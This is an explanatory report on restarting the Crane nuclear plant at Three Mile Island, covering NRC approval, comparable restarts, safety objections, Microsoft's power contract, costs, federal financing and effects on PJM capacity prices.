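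The company is reviewing and testing the plant's other equipment against the limits that will apply after restart. It also has to rebuild programs that a closed plant does not need, including fire protection, regular inspection of pipes and valves, and limits on working hours.

Constellation now has to rebuild much of its training program. The NRC must check that the plant's simulator still matches the certified version before the company can rely on it to train reactor operators. Constellation is also seeking accreditation for its training from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident. Training was among the last issues in the 1985 dispute.

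The restart will cost about $1.6 billion, while keeping Unit 1 open from 2019 to 2027 would have cost about $280 million at the illustrative loss of $35 million a year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out major repairs that the plant might have needed in those years, and because Exelon had no customer in 2019 offering what Microsoft later agreed to pay. But it suggests that closing a working reactor and reopening it costs more than running it at a loss until prices improve.

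### Palisades and Duane Arnold

Palisades is further along than Crane, and it shows that a restart can still run into trouble after the NRC approves it. Holtec bought the plant in 2022 to dismantle it but soon decided to reopen it, with encouragement and money from Michigan. Its exemption took effect on August 25, 2025. The reactor was supposed to be running by the start of 2026, but equipment and safety problems prevented this, according to *Refueling paused at Palisades nuclear power plant* (Arney, 2026).

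Some of the delay came from the plant's age and condition. Holtec had to reinforce many of the tubes in the two steam generators and replace the nozzles through which the control rod drives enter the reactor vessel, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades* (2026). Unit 1's steam generators are newer, so Constellation should not need to make the same tube repairs, although its reactor will have been idle for longer than the one at Palisades.

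Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades on August 30, 2026. That day, a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) tilted after the loading machine released it. Holtec announced on September 21 that loading was on hold. Its ordinary equipment could not recover the assembly, so it had a special lifting device designed and built in two weeks. The NRC had to approve a one-time emergency change to the licensing basis before Holtec could use the device, according to World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026).

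The pause is now over. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that by November 30 Holtec had loaded all 204 assemblies, closed the reactor vessel and put the plant into cold shutdown, with the reactor's cooling water below 200 degrees Fahrenheit. Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, heat the plant, start a chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. It has a contract to supply power by March 2027. Palisades had still not produced electricity more than 15 months after the exemption took effect.

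Crane's schedule is tighter. Constellation is doing much of the repair work before it has approval, which should shorten the wait afterward. But a mishap like the one at Palisades, which stopped fuel loading for weeks, could push the restart past the middle of 2027.

Duane Arnold, a single reactor in Iowa owned by NextEra Energy, also closed mainly for economic reasons. NextEra planned to shut it in October 2020, and switching to cheaper sources, including wind, was expected to save customers $300 million. In August a severe windstorm damaged the plant, and it never reopened. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, said that after looking at its condition the company "felt really good about the ability to bring it back," according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). As with Unit 1, the owner had thought the plant uneconomic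 but later found it could still be worth repairing.

### The safety objections

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects to the standard that all three restarts have to meet. Most American plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that period, but climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. Lyman told the Associated Press that the owners could restore the plants if they set the right level of safety and paid for it, but said "that's not happening at this point."

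The NRC's review only partly addresses Lyman's concern. Constellation is asking mainly to restore the rules and plans that applied in 2019, so approval would mean that Unit 1 again met the NRC's safety requirements from that year. Those requirements had changed since the 1970s. After a tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, the NRC required owners to keep portable pumps and generators for disasters worse than their plants were designed to withstand. Constellation must restore this program too. Lyman's general point about old designs is reasonable, but in his reported comments he identifies no particular storm or flood that Unit 1 could not withstand.

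Eric Epstein, a member of Three Mile Island Alert, the citizens' group that fought the 1985 restart, told Inside Climate News in March 2025 that Constellation lacked access to enough cooling water and that the amount of nuclear waste on the island would "double or triple." In its statement for the same article, Constellation discussed the demand for electricity from AI but did not address either claim.

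Unit 1 took its cooling water from the Susquehanna until 2019, so the river had enough for it then. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission will partly decide whether the plant may do so again, because the plant needs the commission's permit. The NRC's finding of no significant environmental impact counts against Epstein's argument but does not replace that permit.

His figure for waste looks too high, at least for used fuel. Unit 1 ran for about 38 years between 1974 and 2019, excluding the long shutdown. If it used fuel at the same average rate after the restart, running until 2034 would add less than a fifth to the total, and running until 2054 would add about 70 percent. But the United States has no permanent storage site for used fuel, so whatever the plant adds may stay on the island for decades.

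Many residents were more worried about evacuation. At the NRC's first public meeting on the restart, in July 2025, Larry Arnold of Susquehanna Township said that there had been no realistic evacuation plan in 1979 and asked for one before Crane opened. NRC officials replied that local and county governments share responsibility for the plans, which the graded exercise will test. Constellation also has to update its estimate of how long an evacuation would take. An exercise can show whether officials communicate and follow their plans, but it can't fully reproduce the traffic if thousands of frightened people leave at once.

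Others at the meeting doubted that the NRC had enough staff, or enough independence from an administration that wanted faster approvals. Erin Carfang, a leader of the NRC panel overseeing the restart, said inspectors would look at the equipment itself rather than accept "just paperwork." *‘Do it right, do it safe’ outweighs ‘don’t do it’* (Thompson, 2025) reports that she expected the agency to spend about 7,500 hours on inspections and reviews, and that she said some experienced staff had delayed retirement to take part. Many speakers supported the restart, often because of the jobs.

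NRC officials conceded at the meeting that they could never rule out another major accident at a nuclear plant. This was more candid than the agency's June 2026 press release, in which Mike King, its executive director for operations, said the environmental review demonstrated a focus on "absolute safety." The legal test is still reasonable assurance, as it was when the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut in 1979.

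## What Microsoft is buying, and whether it adds power for AI

On September 20, 2024, exactly five years after Unit 1 shut down, Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy all of the reactor's output for 20 years. The sale depends on the NRC approving the restart. Microsoft's *Accelerating the addition of carbon-free energy*, published the same day, describes the power as a "net-new" supply for the PJM grid. That is a claim of additionality, meaning that the purchase causes electricity to be generated that otherwise would not have been.

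### The terms of the agreement

Constellation's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, describes a fixed-price contract for the plant's full output, about 7 million MWh a year. Power Magazine's *Constellation Races to Revive Crane Nuclear Plant Amid Tight Timelines, Market Shifts* reports that Microsoft is buying electricity, capacity and carbon-free attributes. Constellation could otherwise sell the capacity in PJM's auction. The attributes let Microsoft count the electricity as carbon-free in its emissions accounts.

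Neither company has published the contract or its price. They also have not disclosed whether the price rises with inflation or what happens if the plant closes early. Constellation has warned investors that missing the contract's deadlines could bring "significant penalties," but has not said how large they would be.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated the price at $110 to $115 per MWh (Srivastava, 2024, *Microsoft may pay Constellation premium in Three Mile Island power agreement*), while Morgan Stanley estimated $98, according to Utility Dive. At 6.95 million MWh a year, Microsoft would pay between $680 million and $800 million annually.

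If deliveries under Microsoft's 20-year contract begin in mid-2027, they should continue until 2047, but the plant's license expires in April 2034. About the last 13 years of deliveries therefore depend on a renewal that Constellation does not plan to request until 2029.

### How the power reaches Microsoft

Unit 1 will feed the PJM grid, and Microsoft's data centers will draw whatever mix of nuclear, gas and other power is on that grid at the time. No private line will connect them to the plant. Constellation said in its announcement that the agreement is meant to help "match" the power Microsoft's data centers in PJM use. Microsoft will do this in its accounts, by counting the plant's carbon-free output against its own consumption.

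Jefferies called the deal "virtual" for this reason. In many virtual contracts, the plant's owner sells the electricity at the market price, then settles the difference from the agreed price with the buyer. If the agreed price were $100 per MWh and the market price $50, the buyer would pay the owner $50 per MWh. If the market price rose to $120, the owner would pay the buyer $20. In *Three Mile Island*, Lockwood instead describes Microsoft buying the power and reselling it locally. The financial result would be much the same, and in both cases the data centers may still run partly on fossil fuels.

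The alternative is to build a data center beside a nuclear plant and send some of the plant's output directly to it. Amazon and Talen Energy proposed this for up to 960 MW at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Utility Dive reported that, after federal and state officials objected to such arrangements, the companies replaced the plan in June 2025 with a contract for power delivered over the grid.

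### What the restart costs

Constellation expected to spend $1.6 billion on the restart between 2024 and 2028, with the largest share, $625 million, in 2026. At 6.95 million MWh a year, the plant would produce 139 million MWh over the contract, so the restart would cost about $12 per MWh.

That figure excludes the cost of financing the project over two decades. Recovering $1.6 billion in 20 equal yearly payments at 8 percent interest would take about $163 million a year, or $23 per MWh. If the NRC refused to renew the license and Constellation had to recover the money in seven years, the cost would rise to about $44 per MWh.

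The restart cost does not include fuel, staff and maintenance. The illustrative running cost for 2019 was $44 per MWh. If inflation has since raised it by 30 percent, to about $57, adding the restart cost would bring the total to about $81. That is below even Morgan Stanley's price estimate. It is also consistent with Constellation's statement to investors that the project exceeds its threshold of a double-digit return.

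Constellation also expects a federal tax credit for clean electricity during the plant's first ten years after the restart. At the full rate of roughly $30 per MWh, the credit would total about $2 billion, more than the cost of the restart.

### The federal loan

In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion toward the restart. The department's page on the loan, *EDF Project*, lists "helping to win the AI race" as one of the loan's purposes. Constellation's earlier announcement of its contract with Microsoft referred to data centers without singling out AI.

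Lyman, the safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Associated Press that the taxpayer money going into restarts should be used to reduce their safety risks. The department is lending up to $4.4 billion for Crane, Palisades and Duane Arnold together. In response to concerns about taxpayers' money, it says Constellation's full credit backs the Crane loan, so the company must repay it even if the plant never runs.

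This answers the worry about default but makes the loan harder to justify. The department said it committed to the loan and closed it in one step because Constellation was such a strong borrower, and a strong borrower could probably have raised the money elsewhere. In 2024 the company planned to pay for the restart with its own cash. By February 2025, nine months before the loan, it had hired more than 200 people and ordered three main transformers. The loan probably lowered the cost of a restart that would have happened anyway. If it cuts Constellation's interest rate by one percentage point, it saves the company about $10 million a year, or $1.40 per MWh.

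In 2024 Constellation told investors that it and Microsoft would fund the project entirely, "not captive monopoly utility ratepayers." The federal loan does not come from ratepayers' electricity bills, but with the loan and the tax credit, taxpayers are helping to pay for a plant whose output Microsoft has bought.

### The rights from Eddystone

PJM agreed to reconnect Crane from 2027, but found that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all its power safely might not be finished until after 2030. Until then, PJM would study each year how much the plant could supply, according to Constellation's (2026) waiver request to FERC.

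To get around the delay, Constellation proposed using capacity interconnection rights from two units at Eddystone, its gas- and oil-burning plant near Philadelphia. Each unit can produce 380 MW and is about 50 years old. Constellation had planned to retire them on May 31, 2025, but the Department of Energy ordered it to keep them available, citing an electricity shortage in PJM. The company therefore needed FERC's permission to take capacity rights from a plant that was still open.

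Constellation argued that the Energy Department had said the two Eddystone units should not count as capacity, according to RTO Insider. Constellation also said the transfer would not delay other projects or cause any known harm to third parties. Eddystone could still sell electricity without the rights.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, argued that the request did not meet the requirements for a waiver. FERC disagreed and approved the request on June 1, 2026. It found that Constellation had acted in good faith and that the waiver was limited, addressed a concrete problem and would not harm others, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026).

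The Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups cited the transfer in their challenge to the Energy Department's orders, arguing that keeping Eddystone open uses transmission capacity that new plants need. This is a better argument against the orders than against Crane, because Constellation had wanted to close the Eddystone units. Environmental and consumer groups, including the Environmental Law & Policy Center, had also protested PJM's plan for dividing the cost of keeping Eddystone open.

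FERC said the waiver could "potentially" let Crane deliver more of its power before the upgrades are complete. Constellation's executives had said the plant could restart in 2027 even without the waiver. The transfer complicates the claim that Crane adds new supply, because 760 MW of Crane would replace 760 MW at Eddystone in PJM's capacity accounts, although Constellation had intended to retire those Eddystone units anyway.

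### Would Unit 1 have stayed shut without Microsoft?

When Constellation announced the contract, Unit 1 had been closed for five years and the company had no permission to run it. The reactor needed $1.6 billion of work, and in 2019 nobody had offered a contract large enough to keep it open. Microsoft therefore has much stronger evidence that its purchase adds power than most buyers of clean power do, since many buy from plants that are already running.

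But PJM's capacity price had also risen, from $28.92 per megawatt per day to $269.92 in the auction of July 2024, two months before the announcement. It has been above $300 since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). At the latest price of $325, selling 760 MW of capacity would bring in about $90 million a year, or $13 for each MWh the plant produces.

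At the illustrative cost of $81 per MWh, Unit 1 could then break even without Microsoft by selling its electricity for about $68, or about $38 during the ten years of the tax credit. An owner confident that capacity prices would stay high might have reopened the plant without a contract. But it would have been risking $1.6 billion on a market that sets capacity prices one year at a time, and a 20-year contract removes most of that risk. New Jersey's investigation found that uncertainty about data center growth and market reforms was discouraging investment in new plants.

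If Microsoft had not signed, another technology company might have. In October 2025 Google signed an agreement supporting the restart of Duane Arnold, another closed reactor.

Microsoft probably caused the restart to happen when it did, but not every MWh under the contract is necessarily additional. If another company would otherwise have signed a similar contract three years later, and the plant would close on the same date either way, Microsoft's purchase adds only three years of output, or about 21 million of the contract's 139 million MWh.

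### Does the power arrive when the demand does?

A nuclear plant suits a data center's daily pattern of use because both run around the clock. Crane will shut down to refuel every two years, and Microsoft's data centers will depend on other plants during those weeks.

Crane's output matches Microsoft's demand less well over several years. Microsoft used 23.6 million MWh of electricity worldwide in its 2023 fiscal year, up from 10.2 million three years earlier, according to Power Magazine. At that rate, Crane's annual output would cover about a year and a half of growth in demand, but the plant will return almost three years after the deal. Until then, other plants have to supply any new data centers.

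Crane also has less capacity than the largest AI projects need. Epoch AI estimated in "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) that the computing equipment at one site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of 946 MW before counting cooling, compared with Crane's 835 MW.

PJM needs much more power than one reactor can provide. PJM's July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement for the year beginning in June 2028, according to BTW Media. Crane's full output equals about an eighth of that gap.

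### Are other customers worse off?

In PJM's capacity auction, new demand can raise the price of all the capacity that PJM buys, including capacity for existing customers. PJM bought 138,318 MW in July 2026 for a total of $16.4 billion, and each increase of $10 per megawatt per day would add about $505 million to the yearly total. Utility Dive reported that Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four main auctions.

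Much of this cost comes from forecast demand. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Customers could therefore pay for demand that never appears.

Bowring said all PJM customers bear this cost, not the data centers themselves, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. Peter Cavan, an executive at Unison Energy, estimated that a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028.

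These totals overstate what customers will pay. PJM (2026) noted that customers who own their supply or have bought it under separate contracts do not pay the auction price on that part of their demand. Microsoft's contract for Crane includes capacity, so it could protect the company from some of the price increases that its data centers help to cause, while households without such contracts would not be protected.

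Crane should help other customers if Microsoft would have built the same data centers without it. The restart would add supply, and in some hours it would replace more expensive gas power and lower the price of electricity. It may not lower capacity bills much at first. PJM caps the capacity price under a settlement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, and without the cap the July price would have been $554.72 instead of $325, according to Techstrong IT. One more reactor probably would not bring the price below the cap, though it would make shortages less likely.

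If the deal instead allowed Microsoft to build data centers it would not otherwise have built, their demand could use up most or all of the new supply, and other customers might gain nothing from Crane. Bowring has proposed a separate capacity auction for data centers, so that they would pay more of the costs they create. Microsoft partly does this by paying for new supply under its contract, but only for 835 MW.

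Constellation also gains from the high prices. For each 1,000 MW that its other plants commit in PJM, it earns $108 million more a year at $325 per MW-day than it did at $28.92.

### Restarts, upgrades and existing plants

Constellation has since signed contracts for new power from running plants rather than a restarted one. On September 30, 2026, it announced a 20-year agreement with Amazon that supports adding 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. On October 6 it announced one with Google for 890 MW of upgrades at 11 reactors. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the Google upgrades and expects to finish the first by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

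An upgrade gets more electricity from a running reactor, for example through a more efficient turbine. Google's upgrades will cost about $4.8 million per megawatt, compared with $1.9 million for restarting Crane. But a restarted plant also needs a full staff and fuel for its entire output.

The added capacity is easy to measure, but it is less clear how much of it results from the buyers' contracts. By June 2025 Constellation had already announced upgrades that could add as much as 1,000 MW by the end of the decade. The Google and Amazon contracts together cover 1,080 MW, so they may partly pay for work that Constellation was already planning. Google is also buying output from 2,700 MW of existing capacity under a separate 15-year agreement. That purchase adds to the supply only if those plants would otherwise have closed.

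Meta's contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois depends even more on that condition. From June 2027, Meta will buy the clean-energy attributes of the 1,092 MW reactor for 20 years, but the deal supports only 30 MW of upgrades. Energy Connects' *Meta’s Deal for Nuclear Power Is Likely Cheaper Than Microsoft’s, Jefferies Says* (2025) reports that Jefferies analyst Paul Zimbardo estimated the price at about $80 per MWh and attributed the difference from the Crane price to the cost of a restart. About a week later, Utility Dive reported a Jefferies estimate of around $70.

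Meta argued that keeping an existing plant open does as much good as adding new clean energy, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. Unit 1's history supports this in principle, since covering its losses from 2019 would probably have cost far less than restarting it.

But the argument only works if Clinton was likely to close. State subsidies had saved the plant in 2017, and they end in 2027. By 2025, however, demand for electricity was much stronger. Tremaine Phillips, a former Michigan utility regulator, told Utility Dive that he thought Clinton would have found a buyer somewhere.
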